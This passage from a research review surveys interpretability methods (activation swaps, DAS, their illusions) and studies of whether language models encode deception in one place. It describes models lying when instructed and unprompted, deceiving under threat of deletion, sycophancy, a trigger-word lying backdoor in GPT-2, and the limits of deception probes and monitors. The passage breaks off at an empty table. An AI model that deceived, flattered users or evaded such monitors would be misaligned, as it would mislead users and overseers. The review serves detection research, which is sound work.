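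Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on one construction at a time and tested them on the others. Some constructions were good sources, meaning that their directions worked on other constructions, and some were good "sinks", meaning that other constructions' directions worked on them. Pseudo-clefts were a particularly strong sink. Common constructions tended to be weaker sinks. The researchers suggest that these appear often enough for a model to develop dedicated mechanisms, which it then reuses for similar but rarer constructions. This is plausible, but the study covers only seven constructions. Two of them, topicalization and relative clauses, didn't fit the trend, and the researchers explained these exceptions only after seeing the results.

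Directions learned on single-clause sentences transferred poorly to sentences with two clauses. They worked at the first few words, where the two kinds of sentence are still identical. The effect dropped at the first verb and recovered gradually towards the second verb, where the gap is. So the mechanism extends beyond single-clause sentences, but it doesn't operate throughout a longer one.

### From constructions to languages

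In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) extended the method to fifteen languages and four models of 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They studied subject-verb agreement, the choice between pronouns such as "he" and "she", and filler-gap sentences. Not every test applied to every language, since Chinese, for instance, has no grammatical number. They learned a direction in one language, then used it to swap activations between paired sentences in another.

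In all four models, the directions transferred across languages better than to the controls. One control paired the same sentences with unrelated, ungrammatical continuations, such as "dog" and "run" after "The man/men beside the car". The weaker transfer to these shows that the swap doesn't affect arbitrary words, but a direction that only promoted "are" and its translations would give the same result. A better control used new grammatical continuations, and the directions mostly transferred to those too. This control wasn't possible for pronouns, so the evidence that the pronoun directions capture something more abstract than translation is weaker.

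Languages with more similar syntax shared more in all nine combinations of construction and word position that the researchers analysed. Being in the same language family was a less consistent predictor of sharing. This pattern is consistent with shared grammatical mechanisms, but languages with similar syntax often share vocabulary and spelling too, so it doesn't by itself show that syntax is responsible.

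This study transferred only the direction between languages. The earlier study also seems to have transferred only the direction between contexts, since the test sentences for each score came from a single construction. Both studies are good evidence that one direction has a similar causal role in several contexts, but less direct evidence that a value from one context can replace a value from another.

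### Portraits, beliefs and memories

A flower can be red in reality, purple in a portrait and yellow in someone's memory. Theories of meaning usually treat these contexts separately because they follow different logics, but the linguist Gilles Fauconnier proposed that people use one operation to set up all such "mental spaces". In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) tested whether language models do the same.

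A typical item says that the cup is blue in reality and green in the painting, then mentions the cup again. The researchers learned a subspace (several perpendicular directions that they swapped together) that controlled which colour the model gave. They then applied it, unchanged, to other types of space, such as beliefs and hypothetical situations. Because even random subspaces changed many answers, they rescaled the results:

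$$\text{transfer index}=\frac{\text{cross-type rate}-\text{random rate}}{\text{within-type rate}-\text{random rate}}.$$

An index of 0 means the subspace works no better than a random one, and 1 means it works as well as on the type used for training. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. The researchers had decided beforehand that 0.7 would count as a shared mechanism, so Qwen2.5-3B and Falcon3-3B passed only narrowly, and both fell below 0.7 on some training runs. Subspaces learned on paintings transferred less well than the others in all three models.

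A swap sometimes succeeded where simpler methods failed. In Qwen, replacing the activation's value along a difference of means changed 58% of answers, the same share as along a random direction. Using a single learned direction changed 88%, and using a four-dimensional subspace changed all of them. Someone who tried only the difference of means would have concluded that the model didn't use a low-dimensional code for the choice of space.

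In a further experiment, Steele and colleagues gave larger models a character who used to believe one thing and now believes another. At the token where the model selects which belief to report, a subspace learned for past beliefs had no effect on present ones, and vice versa. But at the token that holds the colour, a subspace learned on either kind of belief transferred to the other at 0.90 or above, compared with 0.03 for a random subspace. The two contexts thus seem to share a variable at one token but not at the other, which complicates the idea of one shared mechanism.

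The experiments' results may have differed because each item in the first experiment contrasted a single imagined situation with reality. A subspace that encoded only "use the value that isn't real" would transfer among all those items but wouldn't help the model choose between two beliefs. Testing whether the selectors for two different imagined spaces are separate would settle this, but Steele and colleagues leave that question open.

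The result of a swap also depends on which use of a variable a researcher tests. In one experiment, the model had to either report an object's colour or apply a rule that sent blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, swapping a subspace learned from the colour reports changed every reported colour but never the recipient. Swapping a subspace learned from the recipients changed every recipient but only 32% of the reported colours. The separation was less clean in Falcon3, where swapping the first subspace also changed 49% of the recipients. If a researcher applied the same approach to lying and looked only at what the model said, a swap could appear to succeed without changing what the model did next.

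### One task, mostly different attention heads

The same answer can also come from largely separate parts of a model. Someone can ask for capital cities with examples (Japan: Tokyo, Chile: Santiago) or with an instruction ("Map a country to its capital city"). *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using *function vectors*.

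To build a function vector from examples, researchers first record the average output of every attention head at the last token of prompts for the task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is. On these prompts, they replace one head's output at a time with its average from the informative prompts and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads that score highest across tasks:

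$$v_t=\sum_{j\in\text{top heads}}\bar a_j^{\,t},$$

where $\bar a_j^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $j$ on task $t$. Adding $v_t$ to the residual stream can make the model perform the task without examples. Davidson and colleagues adapted this to instructions by using irrelevant text, or instructions for other tasks, in place of the shuffled examples. The resulting vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models.

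Of the 20 most important heads for each kind of prompt, only 7 were shared in the Llama-3.2-3B models and 4 in the Llama-3.1-8B models. That is still far more than chance. Two random sets of 20 would share an average of 0.6 heads in the smaller models, which have 672 heads, and 0.4 in the larger ones.

Heads selected with instructions were fairly useful for building a vector from examples, but heads selected with examples were less useful for building one from instructions. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding either alone, which suggests that they contain different information. However, adding one vector twice worked about as well in some cases, so part of the benefit may just come from making a larger change to the activations.

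A cutoff at 20 probably exaggerates the difference, because a head that ranks 20th for one kind of prompt and 21st for the other counts as unshared. This matters most for instructions, whose effects were spread more thinly across heads. More importantly, different heads can produce the same output. If one set of heads adds a vector meaning "give the capital" on example prompts, and another adds the same vector on instruction prompts, later layers can use a single variable in both cases. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that they can't prove that no common representation exists. To look for one, a researcher could learn a direction in the residual stream after these heads, then swap its value from an instruction prompt into an example prompt.

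### Any algorithm in any network

A successful swap is evidence about a network only if the swap could have failed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a swap can be guaranteed to succeed if the researcher may divide an activation into parts by any method. DAS converts the activation to new coordinates, swaps some of them, and converts the result back. The function that produces the new coordinates is called an alignment map. Ordinary DAS uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible function.

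The earlier point about contrived definitions rests on a theorem that, with unrestricted maps, every network that performs a task implements every algorithm for it. The theorem mainly assumes that different inputs always produce different activations, that for each possible output, every layer has some activation that can lead to it, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps in order. The set of possible inputs must also be countable, as it is for text.

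A swap can produce the required answer even if the network has none of the algorithm's variables. Because every input leaves a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input and output the values those variables would have. After the swap, the map can translate the edited values into an activation that makes the later layers give the required answer.

This problem also appears in experiments. In one task, the model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and it must name the recipient, Juana. The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. With a non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached 100% swap accuracy on Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. They call this a dilemma because a restricted map could miss any features that are encoded non-linearly, but success with an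 unrestricted map is uninformative.

### Waking a dormant pathway

Even a single straight direction can produce a misleading swap. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example with three coordinates. The network turns an input $x$ into the activation $(x, 0, x)$ and then computes

$$y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3,$$

so the output always equals the input. The first coordinate varies with the input, but the output ignores it. The second could change the output, but it is always 0. Only the third carries the input to the output.

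We now swap along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which doesn't involve the third coordinate. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, the base activation is $(1,0,1)$ and the source activation is $(5,0,5)$. The swap adds $(2,2,0)$ to the base and gives $(3,2,1)$. The output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as if we had replaced the input 1 with 5. This happens because the swap uses the difference in the first coordinate to change the second, which is always 0 without the swap.

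Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. They swapped information about the order of the names and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model, on average, prefers the wrong name.

| What they swapped | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| All hidden activations of the MLP in layer 8 | −8% |
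| One learned direction in those activations | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the MLP's output ignores | 13.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |
| One learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |

Swapping all of the MLP's activations slightly helped the model, but swapping just one direction within them hurt it a lot. If that direction were simply how the MLP passed on the order of the names, swapping all the activations should have hurt the model too.

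Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and that the illusions found in practice come from the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The three-coordinate example lends some support to the first point. Swapping only the third coordinate, supposedly the correct intervention, gives $(1,0,5)$, which the network never produces either, because its first and third coordinates are always equal. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating this small network would give the "illusory" direction the role of the genuine one.

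The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss in this way. A redescription that made the learned direction genuine would have to mix the MLP's activations with those of other components. Otherwise, the MLP would have to contain two copies of the information whose effects normally cancel, and Makelov and colleagues argue that nearly every MLP between two communicating components would then have to contain such a pair. I think the reply works better against the definition than against the practical warning. Geiger also co-authored the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), so the two sides may not disagree much.

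The warning applies less strongly to the residual stream, where the filler-gap and multilingual studies both made their swaps. At least three quarters of the dimensions in the GPT-2 MLP's hidden activations have no effect on its output, so many directions can vary with a property without affecting that output. The residual stream has no comparable built-in space where changes leave everything downstream unaffected.

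### Activations the model would not produce

A swapped activation combines parts from two contexts, and the combination may never occur naturally even if each part does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) compares natural activations with edited ones for three common methods, including DAS. All three moved activations away from their natural distribution, even when the edited model behaved as intended.

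This is harmless if the unnatural part has no effect on later layers, but it is a problem if that part triggers a computation the model doesn't normally perform, as in Makelov and colleagues' example. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) evaluates methods for detecting the harmful cases, using interventions for which the correct verdict is known.

A swap can mislead even when the edit is a natural size. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that a swap along one direction can activate a dormant pathway even though it never moves the base further than the distance between base and source. In the three-coordinate example, the misleading edit has a length of about 2.8, while the source and base are about 5.7 apart, so the edit would pass the length check that helps with steering vectors.

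A more useful check is to swap the whole activation at the same place and compare the effects. This works best when source and base differ only in the property of interest, since swapping the whole activation also brings in any other differences. *Whose Effect Is It?* also notes that swapping even the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider genuine had a larger effect than swapping the whole residual stream, so the comparison isn't a simple pass-or-fail test.

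### How far the replies go

Restricting the alignment map to a simple one, such as a rotation, answers much of Sutter and colleagues' objection. In their largest Pythia model, linear maps became more accurate as the model learned the task and were close to perfect only at the end of training. An eight-layer non-linear map was nearly perfect throughout, even before training. But swaps using linear maps were sometimes more accurate than the network itself was on the task, so the maps may contribute part of the solution. Even the simplest kind of map can mislead, as Makelov and colleagues' direction did. *Parasite Features* (2026) likewise finds that some linear maps connect causally unrelated features, so that the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether its verb is singular or plural. Pure rotations are less prone to this, but they fail on some tasks that need a more flexible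 map.

Testing on new contexts is a stronger safeguard against a map that has memorised its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in training and testing, their non-linear map failed. The filler-gap directions were tested on a construction absent from training, which is a much harder test than new sentences from the same template.

However, a direction that works through a dormant pathway could also pass a test on a new context. The misleading direction in the three-coordinate example is the sum of a probe direction, which varies with the property, and a steering vector, which changes the output. Suppose one coordinate is higher for both instructed and unprompted lies but has no effect, while another is always 0 but would cause a lie in either context if it rose. Swapping along their sum would then make the model lie in both contexts, even if the two kinds of lying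 normally arose from separate computations. Testing on held-out contexts can rule out a coincidence in the training data, but not this combination of shared information and a shared effect.

Running the same search on an untrained copy of the model shows how much of the success comes from the search itself. If a method scores 100% on random weights, its 100% on the trained model isn't evidence of anything the model learned. A low score on random weights is evidence against overfitting, but the search may still have found a dormant pathway that exists only in the trained model. Makelov and colleagues expect such pathways to appear between components that have learned to communicate.

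In response to the theorem, Geiger and colleagues argue that a contrived map can show that a network implements an algorithm without helping anyone predict the network's behaviour on new inputs. They argue that a good explanation usually has to support such predictions, including those about behaviour after further training. They cite work in which locating variables with linear maps helped predict whether a model would succeed on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in an unfamiliar currency.

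This makes the claim of a shared variable testable. If two kinds of lying share a variable, we might expect a direction learned on them to work on a third kind, and training the model to change how it uses the variable in one context should affect its behaviour in the other. The account doesn't specify which maps will produce good predictions, though, and Geiger and colleagues expect the answer to vary between systems and tasks. If a direction works in two contexts, that is some evidence that it will work in a third, but the strength of that evidence depends on how different the third is.

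### Transplanting and erasing

Inserting an activation recorded during a lie into a run where the model answers honestly tests whether that activation is *sufficient* to produce a lie, given everything else in the honest run. It doesn't test whether the activation is *necessary*, meaning that lies normally depend on it. To test that, the researcher has to start with a lie, remove the activation and see whether the model becomes honest.

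Copying a variable into another context can reveal an effect that erasing it misses, and vice versa. Suppose a network lies whenever $g$ or $k$ is positive, and both are positive in ordinary lies. Copying $g$ from a lie into an honest answer produces a lie, but erasing $g$ from a lie changes nothing because $k$ is still there. Now suppose the network lies only when both are positive. Erasing $g$ makes it honest, but copying $g$ alone into an honest answer where $k$ is not positive does nothing. A researcher who only copied would find a lying variable in the first network and none in the second, and one who only erased would conclude the opposite.

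Transplanting a variable's value between two contexts can show that the variable is able to cause a behavior in both, but not that it normally does. For example, it might be the main cause of instructed lies but only capable of causing unprompted ones. Erasing the value, if done alone, may disrupt more than intended, as with removing steering directions. If inserting the value produces a specific lie and erasing it produces the specific true answer, disruption is a poor explanation for the results.

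The method of erasure also matters, because setting a coordinate to 0 makes little sense if it normally lies between 10 and 11. Replacing it with its average, or with its value from an honest answer, is less disruptive. The second option is another swap, with the honest answer as the source and the lie as the base. Boguraev and colleagues' filler-gap training data included both sentences of every pair, so their swaps presumably removed gaps as well as inserting them. Erasure along a learned direction can still work through a dormant pathway, so the comparison with a whole-activation swap is still needed.

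Another reason a failed erasure is hard to interpret is that the model may compensate for it. Makelov and colleagues cite evidence that a normally inactive component can take over when researchers disable another. Steele and colleagues found that models re-read a colour from the earlier text when they needed it, instead of storing it in one lasting place. Erasing a value at one token may then have no effect because the model retrieves it again at the next. A researcher would have to erase the value at every token and layer where it could reappear before concluding that it is unnecessary.

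As with steering, researchers have to run both tests in both directions between the contexts, because the results can differ by direction. Grammatical constructions differed as sources and sinks, paintings transferred less well to other spaces, and heads selected with instructions were more useful for examples than heads selected with examples were for instructions. In the earlier example with two thresholds, moving the value from an unprompted lie into the instructed context produced a lie, but moving the value from an instructed lie into the unprompted context had no effect. Instructed lies are much easier to collect, so researchers will be tempted to learn a direction from them and test it only on unprompted lies. A success would show that something in instructed lying can cause unprompted lying, but unprompted lying might also depend on a second variable that plays no part in instructed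 lying.

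## Is deception one concept inside a language model?

"Deception" covers several kinds of behaviour. A model can state something false, leave out a fact that the listener needs, or deny knowing something it knows. It can say false things because it is playing a character who would say them. It can also strategically conceal something, such as an ability, by failing a test on purpose because a good score would lead to restrictions. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) divides most kinds of deception into a behavioural form and a strategic form, which serves a goal. For example, a model might make up a citation because citations usually appear at that point in an essay (behavioural) or because it is trying to persuade the reader (strategic).

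The word "deception" fits all of these because each may leave somebody with a false belief. That shared effect on the listener isn't evidence that the model sets one internal variable whenever it deceives. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four processes that can produce the same surface behaviour: following an ambiguous instruction, completing a story, applying a rule of thumb that training rewarded, and pursuing a goal. Two responses that count as deceptive could therefore have separate causes inside the model.

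### Instructed and unprompted lying

Luikham's study of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct reports similarity scores, probe transfers and steering transfers for a single pair of contexts, unprompted scenarios and instructed prompts. In one of the unprompted scenarios, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a guard failed and a press injured a worker. According to the system prompt, reporting the incident will bring a stop-work order and heavy fines. The user then asks whether a guard failure caused an injury. The instructed prompts start with definitions of several types of deception and end with an order to answer honestly or to deceive in a particular way.

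Over the response tokens at layer 35, the deception directions from the two contexts had a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, so they shared 27% and 19% of their squared length. Luikham compares these cosines with the 0.011 expected of random directions, which is a very low threshold. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, got a higher threshold for a different pair of directions by shuffling the labels and recomputing the cosine. In Llama-3.1-8B, a smaller relative of Luikham's model, 5% of the shuffled cosines exceeded 0.38. Both of Luikham's cosines are above 0.38, though omission only narrowly, and the threshold for the larger model could be different.

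At the last token of the prompt, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008. The honest and deceptive versions of an instructed prompt differ only in the instruction to be honest or to deceive, so the direction at that token mostly reflects that instruction, which the unprompted scenarios don't contain. The overlap appears once the model is writing. Part of it could come from wording that deceptive answers share, such as a flat "no" to an awkward question.

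Probes transferred well, but better from unprompted to instructed lies than the other way round. All of these were tested on response tokens:

| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed responses | Instructed | 1.000 |
| Unprompted responses | Instructed | 0.999 |
| Unprompted responses | Unprompted | 0.981 |
| Instructed prompts, last token | Unprompted | 0.918 |

Luikham suggests two possible reasons why a probe trained on unprompted deception generalises better. Unprompted deception may leave subtler traces, so a probe that can find them also works in other settings, or the judge's noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on quirks of the training setting. Another possible reason is that a probe trained on unprompted lies can't learn to detect an order to lie instead of the lie itself.

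The 0.918 also depended on choosing the right layer. The same kind of probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.500 at layers 20 and 25, which is no better than guessing, and 0.873 at layer 35. A developer without labelled examples of unprompted lies wouldn't know which layer to use.

Probes trained to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty transferred much worse from instructed to unprompted responses than the other way. After training on instructed responses, they correctly classified 99.5% of honest unprompted responses but only 39% of omissions and 16% of fabrications. Probes trained on unprompted responses correctly classified at least 92% of each instructed type. The model might encode the types differently when it deceives without being told to. A general shift in the scores could also make a probe classify most deceptive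 responses as honest.

For steering, Luikham took vectors from the last prompt token and applied them at layers 19 to 32. The judge scored each response from 0 to 100 for each type of deception, and these are the averages:

| Prompts | Type | Unsteered | Instructed vector added | Unprompted vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprompted | Fabrication | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 |
| Unprompted | Omission | 49.7 | 75.5 | 87.8 |
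| Ordered to be honest | Fabrication | 0.0 | 78.3 | 22.4 |
| Ordered to be honest | Omission | 1.1 | 82.1 | 80.9 |

None of six random vectors raised any of these averages by more than about five points. Luikham concludes that instructed vectors generally steer better. The fabrication results clearly support this, but the unprompted vector did about as well or better on omission. The effects of subtraction also transferred, since subtracting the instructed vector lowered unprompted omission from 49.7 to 17.4, and subtracting the unprompted vector lowered instructed fabrication from 92.8 to 37.8.

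This transfer may not come from the component that gives the response directions a cosine of about 0.5, because the steering vectors came from the last prompt token. There, the two contexts' directions were almost perpendicular at layer 35, and a probe trained and tested on unprompted examples had an AUROC of only 0.604. The instructed vector may transfer for a simpler reason. It is the difference between prompts that order deception and prompts that order honesty, so adding it may work like adding an order to deceive to the prompt, and subtracting it like adding an order to be honest. Either could change what the model does in the factory scenario even if its unprompted lies normally have a different cause. The unprompted vector contains no order, so its effect on instructed prompts is better evidence of a shared effect.

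The model rarely fabricated without an order, so Luikham also looked at only the unprompted scenarios where it had. Subtracting the instructed vector brought the fabrication score below 50 in 28 of these 29 scenarios (96.55%), and subtracting the unprompted vector did so in 25 (86.2%), only three fewer. Random vectors did so far less often, in 35% of scenarios on average, probably because some of the original responses were borderline and almost any disturbance could push their scores below 50.

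Random vectors are a rather weak control here because they disturbed the model less than the two fabrication vectors did. They raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) on ordinary text from 4.81 to about 5.2, while the fabrication vectors raised it to 7.28 and 8.11.

The study covers one model, and another model, GPT-5 mini, wrote the scenarios. Across 120 cases, the judge and a human rater agreed 85% of the time on whether a response was a fabrication and 82% of the time on whether it was an omission. They sometimes disagreed because the judge counted an answer as an omission when it left out details the user didn't need.

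### Does each kind of deception need its own detector?

Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of training instruction explained about 71% of the variation in probe performance on Llama-3.3-70B, almost the same share as on Gemma-2-9B. They then wrote sixteen pairs of prompts for Gemma to find out whether different kinds of deception call for different instructions. Each pair targeted one kind, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies, and they tested the resulting probes on ten datasets.

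A probe trained with a generic instruction to be deceptive had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best of the sixteen probes for each dataset gave 0.797. The last figure is too high because the choice used the test labels. Still, different probes do seem to work best on different datasets. When Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick.

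It is less clear that the probes detect the types they are named after. On artificial datasets built for each type, the matching probe was among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with 3 expected by chance. For evasion, hoaxes and forgery, many of the other probes also did well, and Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may partly detect a shared signal of intent to deceive. They also grouped the probes by how closely their scores correlated. Forgery was grouped with white lies and exaggeration, while counterfeiting, which is nearly the same as forgery, was in a group by itself. This grouping looks like it reflects the prompts' wording more than how the model divides up deception.

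The generic probe's worst result, an AUROC of 0.374, came from a dataset that questions models under pressure to lie. In one example, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who has to protect the company's reputation, and the probe flagged a truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a mismatch between the answer and the role. If so, this result is not a reason to train a separate probe for each type of lie, because the generic probe wasn't detecting lies.

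Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested four hypotheses about how Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters encode deception. Deception might lie along one direction, in a subspace of several directions, or in a cone, where any mixture of certain directions in positive amounts counts as deceptive. The fourth hypothesis is that the probes detect only the model's uncertainty about its next word.

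Uncertainty was the easiest explanation to dismiss. Its correlation with the deception signal reached 0.454, but removing what it explained changed the AUROC by at most 0.004. A single direction gave an AUROC of only 0.61 to 0.80. The subspace also failed its test, since no dimension in any domain was significant against shuffled labels. Probes with five or more dimensions still recovered the signal, which Kumar attributes to many features that are each too weak to pass the test alone. A cone made from a few directions lies inside the subspace they span, so the failed subspace test is also evidence against a small cone.

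Despite these rejections, a direction that can be used to detect deception within a given domain does exist, because a linear probe on five dimensions computes one weighted sum, which is a direction in the full space. Only the attempt to find it with a single dimension failed. Kumar also found that probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 collapsed when the style of the text changed, but training on varied styles brought the average AUROC back to about 0.98 on new styles. Much of the fragility therefore came from narrow training data. Transfer between domains also failed, which Kumar attributes to the geometry of the activations rather than a poor choice of layer.

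### Training a model to report its lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a study published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected lies that open models told in twelve settings. They mostly did this by asking a question neutrally, asking it again under pressure, and looking for contradictory answers. In one setting, the model plays chess under a threat of deletion if its rating gets too high, then vouches for a bad move.

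After Gemma 3 models were fine-tuned to read a transcript and answer whether they had lied, their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training. On other kinds it reached only about 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this fine-tuning. Training on a wider mix of lies didn't help. Some training did transfer to other lies. Training on one kind of sycophancy helped with others, and training on false claims of being unable to draw with text characters helped with the chess lies. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play.

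This is different evidence from a failed probe. A probe scores the activations of an unchanged model, often the ones it computes while lying. Hopkins and colleagues changed the model's weights by training it to give a verdict on a finished transcript. Even if every lie set the same variable, the training could have taught the model to rely on easier cues, such as a claim of inability. The model might also be unable to report the cause of its answer. In one setting, earlier examples taught models to choose whichever option had a star next to it, and the models then justified their choices with scientific arguments. If the process that writes the justification has no access to the role of the star, the model cannot report that the star caused its choice.

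A high score would also have been ambiguous, because a good reader can often spot a lie in a transcript without seeing the liar's internal state. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 when asked directly, without fine-tuning, and models generally did better when asked whether "the AI" had lied than when asked whether they themselves had. The labels are also uncertain, since a GPT-5 judge changed about a quarter of them. The scores of 0.70 to 0.75 are therefore good evidence that this kind of training doesn't produce a general lie detector, but weak evidence about whether different lies share a direction.

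### The case for a common core

To tell any kind of deliberate lie, a model has to retain the true answer, or at least register that another answer is false, and keep that information from determining what it writes. A network that learned to tell many kinds of lie might well reuse the same components for this. Some probe results are consistent with this, such as the transfer from instructed deception to insider trading that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found, but interventions provide stronger evidence.

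In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) studied four models that reason in writing before they answer. They placed the models in five settings that reward deception without instructing the models to deceive: playing a bluffing card game, guiding someone through a maze for a fee per instruction, giving investment advice on commission, selling a used car and negotiating a job offer. To find where a model committed to deceiving, they cut off its reasoning after a given sentence, generated 50 continuations, and measured the share that ended in deception. They classified a sentence as a commitment if it raised this share by more than 30 percentage points.

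They then looked for attention heads that support the commitment in the card game. They replaced these heads' activations from the deceptive sentence with activations from an honest sentence that continued the same reasoning. Doing this at fewer than 10% of the heads made the deceptive sentence 45% to 75% less likely. Using the same heads in the other four settings made deceptive sentences 31% to 77% less likely, while using random heads usually produced a reduction of less than 15%.

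This is good evidence that the same parts of the model matter in several kinds of unprompted deception. It doesn't show that the activations in those parts are interchangeable across settings, because the honest activations always came from the same setting as the lie. Inserting them could also make the exact deceptive sentence less likely simply because the honest sentence is worded differently. Inserting activations from a differently worded lie, taken from the same point in the reasoning, would test this. A steering test avoids the problem by counting lies instead of scoring one sentence. In one model, a vector from the card game lowered the rate of deception in every setting, from 63.0% to 51.9% on average.

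Pandey makes a more ambitious claim, based on twelve models from five companies. When a user states a wrong answer and asks "Am I correct?", a model may agree even when it could identify the answer as wrong, a behaviour called sycophancy. Pandey ranked each model's attention heads by how differently they responded to users' wrong and right answers, then by how differently they responded to false and true statements in a quiz. Between 40% and 87% of the top heads were the same in both rankings, depending on the model. In Gemma-2-2B, switching off the 13 shared heads raised agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on the quiz barely changed. In the two models where Pandey traced the connections between heads in detail, the effects of individual connections also correlated at above 0.97 across sycophancy, the quiz and instructed lying.

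Pandey concludes in the title that models know the user is wrong and agree anyway, and the Gemma result supports this. But Pandey uses "lying" for the quiz, in which the model judges a statement and deceives nobody. The sycophancy comparison also sorts prompts by whether the user is wrong, not by whether the model agrees. Both rankings therefore pick out heads that respond to a false claim in the prompt, so the two tasks may share a record that something is false rather than a decision to deceive.

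Instructed lying is the real test, and its overlap with sycophancy in Gemma-2-2B was smaller. The two tasks shared 6 of their top 15 heads, hardly more than the 5 of 15 that sycophancy shared with a control task that didn't involve judging correctness. The overlap was larger in other models, up to 25 of 34 heads in Qwen3-8B. But in Qwen3-8B, switching off the heads shared by sycophancy and the quiz *lowered* sycophancy by 61 percentage points, so these heads don't have the same role in every model.

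Nyoma offers a more direct test of whether a model's lies differ from its mistakes. One copy of GPT-2 learned to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and another learned only the wrong answers. If lying involves a conflict with the truth, only the copy with the trigger should show it. Nyoma measured conflict by how much of a prompt's activations remained after removing their eight main directions, using

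$$\text{residual rank}=1-\frac{\sigma_1+\dots+\sigma_8}{\sum_i\sigma_i},$$

where the $\sigma_i$ are the sizes of the directions, largest first. This was 0.165 for triggered lies and 0.077 for the copy that knew only wrong answers.

However, the trigger makes the prompt longer, which strongly affects this measure. Eight tokens have at most eight directions, so nothing remains, and each further token can add to the remainder. In a later test on Qwen, Nyoma padded the honest prompts to the same length as the deceptive ones, and the difference persisted. But the padding was one word repeated, which probably adds less variety than as much ordinary text would. The signature may be real, but these controls don't separate it from the effect of prompt variety.

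### The case for a family of separate states

Different kinds of deception also require a model to do different things. To fabricate, it has to come up with a plausible alternative, while to omit something it only has to leave it out. A denial of knowledge may be little more than a stock phrase the model learned to use with dangerous questions. Smith and colleagues expect simpler kinds of deception to have their own mechanisms, with nothing common to all of them. They compare lie detection to an interrogation, which can work because people are often stressed when they lie. But people can lie without being stressed, and a model might have no equivalent of stress.

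They allow for one exception. In 2025, models that deceived strategically usually wrote out their plan in their reasoning, which gave those lies something in common. Writing out the plan could be a cause of the deception or only a by-product, and this shared feature would disappear if models learned to plan without writing it down.

The findings that suggest deception is not one concept come from quite different methods. Ying and colleagues' probes for ordinary falsehood performed close to chance on sycophantic lies. Al Zami and colleagues' directions from deceptive roles mostly failed to separate false denials from honest ones once the wording matched. Hopkins and colleagues' detectors transferred between settings that looked alike on the surface. Even Pandey found that when models agreed with users' opinions on matters of taste, many of the same heads were involved, but the direction was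 nearly perpendicular to the one for factual errors.

Each of these failures could have another explanation, such as a probe that learned the wrong direction or labels that don't identify real lies, but it would be a surprising coincidence if they all did. However, most of them are failures to detect deception, and they don't show whether the later layers respond to the different states in the same way.

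The two cases are compatible if they concern different parts of the process. A model could have a single representation of whether a claim is false and several separate mechanisms for asserting the claim anyway. That would explain why Pandey finds so much in common between tasks that involve false claims, while detectors of deceptive behaviour transfer so unevenly. The shared representation would also be active when the model honestly corrects a user's mistake, so a monitor that relied on it would raise false alarms.

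### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to have swapped activations between an instructed lie and an unprompted one. None appears to have erased a variable found in one kind of lie and checked the other kind with a whole-activation comparison, either. Luikham subtracted steering vectors. Subtracting a vector shifts an activation by a fixed amount whatever its starting value, which is different from removing a variable or replacing its value.

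Pandey's work on Mistral-7B comes closest to testing whether erasing a direction found in one context changes behavior in another. Removing the direction for false statements reduced sycophancy by 14%, but removing the sycophancy direction left performance on the true-or-false task unchanged or slightly better. After further training against sycophancy, both removals had an effect, of 22% and 18%. The one-way result before that training suggests that the two directions aren't simply two estimates of the same variable. Oddly, removing the direction for false statements made Mistral agree with wrong users less, whereas switching off the shared heads in Gemma had made that model agree with them more.

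The table shows how far the evidence supports each of the four claims. "In part" means that the directions overlap or a probe transfers, but this does not show that the model encodes the property the same way in both contexts.

| Study and contexts | Shared information | Shared direction | Shared effect | Shared variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
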